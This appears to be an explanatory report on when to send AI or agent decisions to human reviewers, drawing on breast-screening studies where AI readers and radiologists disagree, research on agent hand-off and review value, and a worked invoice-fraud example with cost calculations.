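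The score ranks cases by risk but doesn't give the probability that any of them is wrong, so a company would still need cases with known outcomes to choose a threshold. The company could use the score in place of the AI judge's uncertainty in Badshah and colleagues' method, whose guarantee doesn't depend on which measure of uncertainty the system uses.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the whole panel agrees on a wrong verdict. Suppose the scores of right and wrong verdicts follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the 69.3%. Escalating the riskiest 10% of sound payments would catch about 28% of the harmful ones. If an escalation costs as much as a false block, this is worthwhile only when more than about 1.7% of the payments the panel unanimously approves are harmful. It also catches only errors that raise some doubt, and a fraudulent request sent from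 the supplier's real mailbox may not raise any.

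## Breast screening: what happens when AI and radiologists disagree

The rules above send doubtful cases to a person, and most of the calculations assume that the person then decides correctly. Breast screening is a good test of that assumption because researchers can see within a few years which of the women sent home turn out to have cancer. Screening programmes in Germany and the UK also have long experience with panels in which two people read every mammogram and either can send it for further review by objecting.

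In breast screening, the proposed decision is to tell a woman that her mammogram is normal. A reader objects by marking it as suspicious, and the safe default is to recall her for more tests. Telling a woman with cancer that her mammogram is normal is a missed harm, and recalling a healthy woman is a false block. Two large studies in different countries have added an AI reader, and they differ in who handles the AI's objections.

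### An alert after the radiologist has decided

The German study, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists used AI support for 260,739 of them. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

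The AI system, from the German company Vara, gives each examination a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It tags the least suspicious scans as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It applies a "safety net" to the most suspicious ones. The radiologist first reads the scan without help. If the radiologist marks it as normal, an alert outlines the suspicious area, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert.

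Eisemann and colleagues set both thresholds using older German screening data. On average, the thresholds tagged about 60% of scans as normal and triggered the safety net for about 1.5%. They describe the safety-net threshold by how often it is triggered and don't say how they weighed a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall. The trigger rate stayed similar in live use, at 1.5% in the AI group and 1.6% in the control group, where the AI scored the scans but nobody saw the results.

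The table follows the alerts in the AI group.

| Stage | Examinations | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the alert threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist saw the alert | 2,233 | 56.4% |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 48.2% |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50.2% |
| Further tests found cancer | 204 | 37.7% |

The alert appears only if the radiologist has marked the scan as normal, so radiologists saw only 2,233 of the 3,959. Recalls that followed an accepted alert found cancer 37.7% of the time, compared with 14.5% for all recalls in the AI group. They accounted for 4.7% of that group's recalls and 12.2% of its cancers.

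Recalls were much less likely to find cancer when the disagreement went the other way. In the AI group, 8,032 scans went to a consensus conference even though the AI had tagged them as normal. The conferences recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 had cancer. That is 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with fewer than three when the recall followed an alert.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that the AI tagged as normal. The AI group's recall rate would have been 15.0% below the control group's, and its cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. But the 20 women's cancers would have been missed. Letting radiologists overrule the AI on these scans is worthwhile only if missing one of those cancers is more than about 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

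### How much of the gain came from the alert

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

This comparison covers the whole AI system, and the radiologists could choose scan by scan whether to use it, after seeing the "normal" tag in the worklist. The AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once, and annotations didn't transfer well between programs when colleagues met to discuss a case. Some radiologists read all the normal-tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. As a result, the AI group had a larger share of easy scans, with 59.4% tagged as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

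Eisemann and colleagues call this selection bias severe and had to change their planned analysis because of it. They instead estimated how likely each scan was to be read with AI, given the radiologists involved and the AI's tag, and gave the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group.

The adjustment changes the results considerably. In the raw figures, the AI group had a higher recall rate than the control group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) and only a slightly higher detection rate (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000). Several checks support the adjusted results, including a placebo test that found almost no difference where there should have been none. Still, some bias could remain if radiologists switched software for reasons that the tag doesn't reflect, and only random assignment would rule that out.

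Even if the adjusted gain is right, the alert may not have caused all of it. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on normal-tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with no AI verdict, so the tags may have left them more time and attention for difficult cases. The tags may also have discouraged unnecessary recalls, which would explain why the recall rate didn't rise even though an alert can only add recalls.

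The paper states that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the alerts, but the published counts don't establish this. For 152,970 women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. If the other radiologist had marked the same scan as suspicious, that scan would have gone to a consensus conference even without the alert. A better estimate would compare these cases with the 3,140 control-group scans that also crossed the alert threshold.

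PRAIM also can't yet show how many cancers radiologists missed when they rejected 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

### Replacing the second reader

The NHS study has that follow-up. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, mostly from 2016, to test what would have happened if Google's mammography AI had replaced the second reader. They left out 8.7% of the women because the AI couldn't handle their scans, for example if they had breast implants. After a few other exclusions, 45,602 remained. Some of the researchers work for Google, as some of the PRAIM researchers work for Vara.

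The panel in the human arm was the two people who had originally read the scan, and in the AI arm the AI replaced the second of them. When a case needed arbitration (the NHS term for settling it by further review), two of 22 experienced readers looked at it together and decided whether to recall the woman. They arbitrated cases from both arms, and their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

The two centres had different arbitration rules. Centre 1 sent a case to arbitration only if the readers disagreed, so two objections led straight to a recall. Centre 2 arbitrated every case in which at least one reader wanted a recall. The study's arbitrations therefore include some cases in which both readers objected. Of the 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 were in the human arm and 5,283 were in the AI arm.

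| | Centre 1, two people | Centre 1, one person and AI | Centre 2, two people | Centre 2, one person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.1% | 50.1% | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |
| Share of women whose scans went to arbitration | 3.9% | 9.4% | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the panel and arbiters recalled, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they didn't recall. Sensitivity looks low because the study counts every cancer found within 39 months. Of the 723 women with cancer, 352 were diagnosed through the original screening, 136 had interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, and 235 were diagnosed at the next round, three years later.

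Across both centres, sensitivity was 48.0% with two people and 49.2% with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was 96.5% with two people and 96.8% with the AI. Warren and colleagues had decided in advance that the AI arm would pass if it was no more than 5 percentage points worse on either measure, and it passed easily.

Before arbitration, the AI arm had a much larger lead, with at least one panel member objecting in 65.4% of the cancer cases, compared with 55.7% in the human arm. Most of that lead came from cancers that the original screening had missed. The percentages imply that the panel with the AI flagged about 124 of those 371 cancers, while the panel of two people flagged about 51. After arbitration, those numbers fell to about 31 and 21.

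Simulated arbitration can miss this effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested the same version of Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS services. Cancer detection rose by 17.7% when the study simulated replacing the second reader, but by less than 3% in Warren and colleagues' study, where people did the arbitration. The two studies used different sets of women, so arbitration may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a forecast of what an extra objector will add also has to predict how people will respond to its objections.

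### The 93 cancers

In 93 cases, the arbiters overruled the AI when it had correctly recommended recalling a woman with cancer. Thirteen of the cancers were found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next round. Warren and colleagues give the figure as 93 out of 8,732 arbitrations. That proportion looks very small because more than a third of the arbitrations took place in the human arm, where there was no AI to overrule, and most of the others concerned healthy women.

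The number of cancers that the AI flagged is a better basis for comparison. The AI marked a suspicious area in about 332 (94.3%) of the cancers found at the original screening, and the arbiters overruled it in 13 of those cases (4%). It also flagged about 105 of the 371 cancers found later, and the arbiters overruled it in 80 (76%). When it flagged women without cancer, they overruled it in 2,307 of 3,124 cases (74%). The arbiters were therefore very good at recognizing the more visible cancers, but they dismissed the AI's flags on the later ones about as often as its flags on women without cancer.

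They could not necessarily have saved all 80 women from a later diagnosis. The AI flagged about 7% of healthy women, so it would have flagged around 26 of the 371 later cancers by chance. It also often marked the wrong place. Of the 93 overruled cases, 84 had a recorded cancer location. The AI's boxes missed the cancer entirely in 36 of those and were right in 24. In another 20, at least one box was right but others were wrong, and in the last four the woman had more than one cancer and the AI found only one of them. Nobody recalled these women, so it is unknown how many of the cancers further tests would have found at that stage.

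The arbiters could also compare a scan with the woman's previous one, if she had one, but the AI couldn't. About 75% of the 93 cases had earlier images, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Warren and colleagues suggest that some arbiters may have dismissed an objection because the area hadn't changed since the last screening. That is often a good reason, but in these cases it led to the wrong answer.

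When arbiters overruled the AI, they spared about 25 healthy women a recall for every cancer they dismissed. By the cost rule, overruling all 2,400 of these objections was better than accepting them all if missing one of the cancers was less than about 25 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. If further tests would have found only half of the cancers, the break-even ratio would be about 50.

### Less reading, more arbitration

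Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of individual readings. The reduction was 46% after including the scans the AI couldn't handle, which two people would still have to read. But arbitrations increased by 142% at centre 1 and 22% at centre 2.

The increase was smaller at centre 2 partly because its readers already objected more often. They knew that any recall would go to arbitration, so marking a scan as suspicious didn't commit anyone to recalling the woman. Before arbitration, the centre's two readers had a combined specificity of 88.8%, compared with 93.6% at centre 1. After arbitration, specificity was almost identical at the two centres. The AI performed about the same at both, so it added many more new disputes at centre 1, where readers had objected less.

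Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, and report a net saving in reading time of 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. Applying the same assumption to their published counts gives smaller savings, about 33% and 34%. Including the women whose scans the AI couldn't handle reduces the overall saving to about 31%. Kelly and colleagues' simulation gave a similar figure, 32%.

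Each additional arbitration replaced about 18 individual readings at centre 1 and about 40 at centre 2, so an arbitration would have to take that many times as long as a reading to cancel the saving. But if only a few senior staff can arbitrate, more than doubling their cases could delay results even while their colleagues have less to do. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) warns that retrospective simulations may underestimate the arbitration workload, because there is little real data on how often AI and readers disagree.

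Moving the threshold also changes the workload. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, found no consistent effect of AI on recall rates. In six studies, recall rates with AI ranged from about 21% lower to 13% higher than without it. The review attributes this variation to the choice of threshold and the way each programme settles disagreements, rather than to the algorithm.

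### Who reviews the objection

In PRAIM, the radiologist whom the AI contradicted was the first to judge its objection. That radiologist could dismiss it alone, and then nobody else would discuss it unless the other reader had also marked the scan as suspicious. If the radiologist accepted the objection, the consensus conference still had to agree, but the radiologist could argue for it there, which the AI couldn't do.

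Another advantage of this arrangement is that the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the AI's, so the system records two independent judgements. Eisemann and colleagues argue that this limits automation bias, the tendency to go along with whatever a machine suggests. The "normal" tag doesn't offer this protection, because it appears before the radiologist opens the scan.

In the NHS study, two people who hadn't made either original decision reviewed the case together, and no single reader could dismiss the AI's objection beforehand. They looked at the current and earlier images first, then saw the human reader's notes and the AI's boxes at the same time. The boxes showed where the AI had found something but not the type of abnormality or how suspicious it looked. Warren and colleagues suggest adding both, which would let arbiters treat a borderline flag differently from a near-certain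 one.

Programmes can also send the AI's objections straight to a conference. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, did this for 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results, and the conference discussed any scan that the radiologists had picked out or that had the AI's highest risk score. The GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), also added a review by senior readers when the AI flagged a scan. It used a sensitive threshold in practice and then simulated a stricter one.

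| Study | Reviews prompted by the AI | Recalls | Cancers | Reviews per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues (PRAIM) | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 11 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 | 10 | 86 |
| GEMINI, threshold in use | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 122 |
| GEMINI, stricter threshold | 896 | 45 | 10 | 90 |

The first row isn't fully comparable with the others. It may include cancers that the second radiologist would have caught, and most of its reviews were quick second looks by one person. The PRAIM threshold was also much stricter, selecting about 1.5% of scans, while the AI flagged 8.0% in Lehnen and colleagues' study and prompted extra reviews for 12.4% of women in GEMINI.

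GEMINI shows the effect of lowering the threshold most clearly, because both of its rows describe the same women. Moving from the stricter threshold to the more sensitive one added 449 reviews and ten recalls, and found one more cancer. About 90% of all the extra reviews took no longer than a routine reading, so finding that cancer required perhaps a few hours of a senior reader's time and nine unnecessary recalls. Many programmes would accept that trade-off, though one cancer is too few to estimate it with any confidence.

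Lehnen and colleagues' results are also a reason to keep the human objectors. The AI found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, but it missed 13 that they found, including four triple-negative cancers, a fast-growing type that is hard to treat. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a less aggressive type. If the AI had replaced one of the two radiologists, the panel would have missed four or five cancers that it caught with all three readers.

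### When most objections are false alarms

When cancer is rare, even a good alert system is usually wrong when it raises an alert. In PRAIM, ten out of eleven alerts that radiologists saw did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. Across both arms of the NHS study, 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations concerned women without cancer. After dismissing many false alarms in a row, a reviewer may start to expect the next alert to be false too.

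Radiologists have some reason to be suspicious of AI because of their experience with older software. Ng and colleagues (2023) write in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* that earlier computer-aided detection led to more recalls, more biopsies and longer reading times without finding more cancers. Warren and colleagues cite an older UK study in which such software made an average of 1.59 false marks per case. Google's AI averaged 0.12 per case in healthy women. But it averaged 1.27 in the 93 cancer cases that arbiters wrongly dismissed, so the correct mark often appeared alongside a false one.

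After the NHS study, 21 of the 22 arbiters completed a survey about the AI. Fifteen said they somewhat trusted it, four moderately, one a lot and one not at all. Twelve thought it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits that are often harmless), and twelve thought it was unreliable when a woman had earlier images. The AI doesn't use earlier images, so the second complaint is well founded.

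A Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that conferences treat AI objections more sceptically than human ones. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the conference recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports rates of 13% and about 3% for invasive cancer alone.

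Despite those figures, the conference may have judged the AI fairly, picking out the few convincing flags and correctly dismissing the rest. Multiplying the recall rate by the share of recalled women who had cancer gives a fairer comparison. For every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, the conference recalled 46 and found about ten cancers. For every 1,000 flagged by a lone radiologist, it recalled 142 and found about five. The conference was probably too lenient toward lone radiologists. Whether it dismissed too many AI flags depends on how many of the women it didn't recall later developed cancer, which the researchers planned to check.

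Reviewers also get little chance to learn from experience. The 110 radiologists in PRAIM's AI group saw an average of about 20 alerts each over roughly 20 months, and those alerts led to fewer than two cancer diagnoses per radiologist. If a radiologist accepts a false alert, further tests usually show within a couple of weeks that the woman is healthy, but if the radiologist rejects a correct one, the cancer may not appear for years, and it may be found at a different clinic. This could gradually make even honest, careful reviewers too quick to dismiss alerts.

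Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers how cases turned out. Before the study, the arbiters practised on 100 cases with the AI's verdict and the true answer, but they received no feedback on the cases they arbitrated. A payments company could also tell its reviewers how their cases turned out, and it would usually know within weeks whether a released payment had gone to a fraudster.

### What a recall costs

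A recall is the cautious choice, but it can cause weeks of anxiety, and some women then have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for testing. Of every 1,000 women in PRAIM, doctors recalled about 42 and recommended a biopsy for ten, and six had cancer. So about 36 had further tests but did not have cancer, and doctors recommended a biopsy for about four of them.

First-time screening produces many more of these false blocks. In PRAIM's AI group, the adjusted recall rate was about 95 per 1,000 at a woman's first screening and 26 at later ones, but the cancer detection rate differed much less (9.3 against 6.2 per 1,000). So roughly one in ten first-time recalls found cancer, compared with one in four later on. This may be partly because women at a first screening have no earlier mammogram for comparison. Kelly and colleagues found that their AI did particularly well on first screenings,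 with 39.3% fewer recalls than the first human reader and 8.8% more cancers detected. A programme could therefore give the AI's assessment more weight at first screenings than at later ones.

Counting every detected cancer as a success can also make caution look better than it is. Some of these cancers are ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cases of DCIS would never cause harm, but doctors can't reliably tell which, so women may have unnecessary treatment. In PRAIM, DCIS accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women in the AI group. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

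The alerts led to 337 recalls of women without cancer and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 1.7 unnecessary recalls for each cancer. But 61 of the 204 were DCIS. If none of those would ever have become dangerous, the alerts led to 143 useful diagnoses and 398 recalls that did no good, or about 2.8 for each useful diagnosis. The true ratio is probably between the two. Some of the women with harmless DCIS would also have had surgery, a much greater harm than a few days of anxiety after a recall.

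Interval cancers are a better test of whether earlier detection helps, because they are the cancers that screening failed to catch in time. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so AI support is unlikely to be much worse than standard double reading, but the trial doesn't show that it prevents interval cancers. MASAI also used AI to decide how many people should read each scan, so it doesn't test PRAIM's alert.

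Screening programmes could also use a milder default than recall. Of the women whom the NHS arbiters sent home against the AI's advice, 3.9% had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study. That risk may be too low to justify immediate tests, but it is high enough to question a three-year wait. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up or additional imaging as possibilities. Giving each of those 2,400 women one extra mammogram after a year would have meant about 26 extra visits for each of the 93 cancers, though some of the cancers would still have been too small to see and others would already have caused symptoms.

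## Choosing cases by whether review would help

Every rule so far escalates a case because the agents disagree about it or because it looks risky. But reviewing a risky case helps only if the reviewer can improve the outcome. The London arbiters, for example, dismissed most of the AI's flags on cancers that were found later. A company with few reviewers therefore needs to estimate how much a reviewer would improve the outcome, as well as how likely harm is.

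### Two invoices with the same risk

Suppose two invoices each have a 20% chance of being fraudulent. The first lists a new bank account, and a reviewer can settle the matter by phoning the supplier at a number the company has on file. The second comes from a new supplier with no independent contact details, so a reviewer can only reread the documents the agents have already read.

Suppose a missed harm costs 100, a false block costs 5, and a review costs 1. Paying either invoice then has an expected cost of 20, and holding it has an expected cost of 4. Reviewing the first invoice costs only 1, because the company then makes the right decision. Reviewing the second costs 5, because the reviewer learns nothing and the company still has to hold the invoice at an expected cost of 4. The company should therefore review the first invoice and hold the second without a review, but a rule based only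 on the 20% chance of harm would have to treat them alike.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the value of intervening at a given point in an agent's work as

τ = Q(intervene) − Q(continue),

where Q is the expected utility of each action, including its costs. A failure score estimates only how continuing will turn out. If continuing and intervening are the only options, intervening is better whenever τ is positive. With a third option, such as stopping, the system has to compare all three utilities. If continuing means paying, τ is 19 for the first invoice and 15 for the second. Review is therefore better than payment for both, but holding the second invoice is better still.

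Recalibrating the risk score can't separate the two invoices. If only 12% of past invoices with a score of 20% were fraudulent, recalibration lowers both scores from 20% to 12%. As long as recalibration keeps invoices in the same order, any cut-off on the new scale selects the same invoices as some cut-off on the old one. Recalibration is still useful when a company compares the score directly with a cost threshold such as 4.8%, because the score then needs to match the actual fraud rate.

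### Replaying an agent to the same point

We can't measure the value of intervening from ordinary records, because they include only what happened after the action the system took. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempted the tasks with a limit of 20 steps. The researchers replayed each attempt to a chosen point and checked that every step matched the original. They then tried three options from that point: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert planning program built into the simulation, and quitting.

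Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0. A hand-off reduced the score by 0.05, and each further step reduced it by 0.01. Quitting was therefore the best choice when neither the agent nor the expert could finish the task, for instance because the agent had already done something irreversible.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the attempt so far, whether the agent would fail if it continued. When the model's failure score was above 0.7, handing off was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed along the scale, so no cut-off could separate them.

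They then changed only what the model learned to predict, keeping the inputs, the type of model and the method of choosing cut-offs the same. The table shows the average regret, which is the utility of the best action minus the utility of the action the system chose. For example, if handing off would have earned 0.85 and the system quit, earning 0, the regret is 0.85. The last row needed a slightly different decision rule because it uses two predictions.

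| What the model learned to predict | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Value of intervening (τ) | 0.152 |
| Whether the hand-off would succeed | 0.124 |
| Utility of handing off | 0.094 |
| Utility of continuing and of handing off, separately | 0.069 |

Predicting τ worked less well than predicting the utility of handing off. One reason is that τ is close to zero whether the agent and the expert would both succeed or both fail, but the system should continue in the first case and quit in the second.

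Recalibrating the agents' stated confidence with Platt scaling, a standard method, cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged at 0.318.

The failure score did poorly partly because its cut-offs were badly chosen, as each run had only 4 to 20 cases for choosing them. In a separate comparison, using the test cases themselves to choose the cut-offs and the order of the actions reduced the failure score's regret from 0.506 to 0.275. A single score trained on hand-off outcomes had a lower regret, 0.229, without that hindsight. The improvement also held in a second set of replays, at points spread through each attempt, where regret fell from 0.295 to 0.098.

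### Fewer hand-offs and more successes

The built-in expert is unusually good at rescuing tasks, so Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 taking over after a hand-off. This time, the system decided again after every step whether to hand off. The controller in the last row was trained on the results of earlier hand-offs to GPT-5.4.

| Rule | Handed off | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Average utility |
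|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24.0% | 76.0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.010 |
| Act on the failure score | 48.0% | 37.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% | −0.146 |
| Trained controller | 35.0% | 45.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 0.020 |

The controller handed off tasks less often than the failure score did, and it succeeded more often. It also succeeded more often than handing off every task would have, so GPT-5.4 must sometimes have failed at tasks that the smaller agent would have finished.

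The utility results are less favorable. Quitting every task immediately scores −0.010, which is better than acting on the failure score and only 0.03 worse than the trained controller. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence interval for that difference, and they acknowledge that the test can't show how much of the controller's improvement came from better hand-offs and how much from quitting at better times.

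In all these tests, the hand-off went to a program or another language model, not a person. A person would probably cost far more than a twentieth of a completed task, and could dismiss a correct warning. The results support measuring what a hand-off achieves, but they don't show how much a payments company would gain from it.

Collecting the data takes extra work, because someone has to try the action that the system didn't take. In ALFWorld, running both continuations took about twice as long as running one. In a separate test with four possible actions, trying a quarter of the extra actions, chosen where the model was least certain, kept 92% of the gain. A payments company could do something similar by giving reviewers old invoices with the known outcomes hidden and recording which kinds they judge correctly.

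### When the failure score is nearly enough

The gains were smaller on the other three benchmarks. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, the hand-off carried out three correct steps and then returned control to the agent. Regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. On GSM8K and HotpotQA, the intervention was only a second attempt by the same model with a calculation or search tool. Regret fell by 0.029 on GSM8K and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, though the HotpotQA result could be due to chance.

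To test whether weak interventions had limited the gains, Zhang and colleagues recalculated both results as if the second attempt always gave the right answer. The gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. This suggests that a weak intervention had limited the gain on GSM8K, while the failure score already provided most of the available benefit on HotpotQA.

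The same calculation shows when a system can use risk alone to decide whether to check. A right answer was worth 1, a wrong one −0.5, and checking subtracted 0.1. If checking always works, it is worth 0.9, while continuing is worth 1 − 1.5p, where p is the probability of failure. Checking is therefore better whenever p exceeds 1/15, or 6.7%, and the remaining gain must come from better estimates of p and better cut-offs. A payments company could likewise rely on risk alone if its reviewers were equally good at resolving every kind of case.

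Interventions can also do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even perfect prediction of failures would add at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting an agent halfway can derail correct work. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm on a coding agent by whether the resulting action fixes the failure. It also recommends giving each option the same number of attempts, since a retry may otherwise look useful only because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck.

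### Which cases to review first

A company may have fifty invoices that a reviewer could help with and time for only ten. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank cases by

review value = r × c × h / q,

where r is the estimated probability that an answer is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer could correct it from the available evidence, h is how serious the error would be, and q is the cost of the review. Ranking by risk uses r alone.

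The researchers tested this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. They made half of the answers wrong by planting errors, such as a changed number or an overstated conclusion. With a budget of 20%, the system could send 144 answers for review.

Park and colleagues measure the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews (the Wrong-Answer Exposure Ratio, or WAER) and the share that remain wrong after review (post-repair residual exposure, or PRRE). Under PRRE, an error counts as fixed only if the system selects it for review and the evidence supports a definite correction. The last column of the table follows from PRRE.

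| Order of review | Wrong answers not reviewed (WAER) | Wrong answers not fixed (PRRE) | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% | 32 |
| By risk | 60.5% | 88.1% | 43 |
| By review value | 60.0% | 71.6% | 102 |

The 144 reviews could cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers, so both rankings found nearly as many errors as possible. Ranking by risk found almost twice as many wrong answers as random review but fixed only 11 more, because most of the answers it selected were errors with no definite correction.

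Much of the improvement comes from the benchmark's design. Park and colleagues chose c by hand for each type of error and gave the highest values to the types that their rules always count as fixable. For example, a wrong number has a c of 1 and is always fixable, while an overstated scope has a c of 0.09 and never is. Raising the two hand-set scores behind c by 0.2 for every type erased the advantage. No human reviewer took part, so the results don't show which errors people would fix.

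Ranking by review value also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. The severity-weighted share of errors that nobody reviewed rose from 54.9% to 66.8%, and in one breakdown by error type, none of the answers with an overstated scope reached a reviewer. PRRE doesn't count any benefit from withholding an answer that a reviewer can't correct, although withholding might be the best way to deal with a serious error. For example, a payments company can hold a suspicious invoice without a reviewer.

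### Ten reviews for forty invoices

Holding is therefore an alternative to review, and it changes which invoices are worth reviewing. Suppose forty invoices are waiting in four groups of ten, and the staff can review only ten. A call to the supplier identifies 90% of frauds and clears 90% of sound payments, but for group C there is nobody to phone, so the reviewer learns nothing new. The table uses the same costs per invoice as before and leaves out the reviewer's time.

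| Group | Chance of fraud | Can the reviewer phone? | Cheapest action without review | Expected cost without review | Expected cost with review | Saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Yes | Hold | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 10% | Yes | Hold | 4.5 | 1.45 | 3.05 |
| C | 10% | No | Hold | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| D | 3% | Yes | Pay | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Ranking by risk fills all ten slots from group A and saves nothing. An invoice that the reviewer clears still has a 14% chance of being fraudulent, above the 4.8% threshold, so the company should hold it anyway. If the company released every invoice that the reviewer cleared, reviewing group A would cost 42 more than holding all ten.

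If the company ranks invoices by the benefit of review, it fills the slots from group B and saves about 30. It would hold groups A and C and pay group D without review. If it had time for ten more reviews, they should go to group D, even though those invoices are the least risky. Groups B and C have the same risk and differ only in the phone call.

Park and colleagues' formula would also rank group A higher if c is 0.9 for any invoice that the reviewer can check by phone. Group A scores 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 = 54, compared with 9 for group B. The formula fits a system that sends out every answer unless someone reviews it. A company with a safe default should instead compare review with the cheapest action it could take without a reviewer.

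For the same reason, review tends to be most valuable near the point where the company would switch from paying to holding. A perfect review saves the smaller of the expected costs of paying (100p) and holding (5(1 − p)), and that saving is largest when p is 4.8%. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) applies similar reasoning to academic conferences. It proposes giving extra reviews to papers near the acceptance threshold, where another opinion is most likely to change the decision, and estimates that each improved decision would cost about $75.

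Better estimates of risk can also save reviewers' time. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model worked out the sequence of treatments for 136 patients, and clinicians reviewed its results. To reduce the remaining error to 5%, they had to review 63 patients when using the system's evidence-based ranking, compared with 84 on average when ordering by the model's confidence and 112 in random order. The model's confidence depended largely on the length of a patient's treatment history, so it was a poor guide to which results were wrong.

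### Testing the agent and the reviewer together

A good order of review doesn't guarantee good decisions, because reviewers make mistakes too. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluate the AI system and its reviewers together. If the system accepts a share c of cases without review and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers correctly resolve a share h of the rest, the combined reliability is

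R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

For example, if the system accepts 70% of cases with 84% accuracy and reviewers get 90% of the others right, R is 85.8%. Some cost models leave out the reviewers' errors. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, counts every escalated mistake as caught, which amounts to setting h at 100%.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records. One audit involved determining whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and audits below a confidence cut-off were treated as referred to a clinician. The researchers chose each cut-off on half of the audits and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the combined reliability was at least 76%.

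GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5% in the first half. But GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of audits to a clinician to qualify, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's mistakes were easier to identify from its confidence. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was about 84% accurate on the audits it didn't send to a clinician, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

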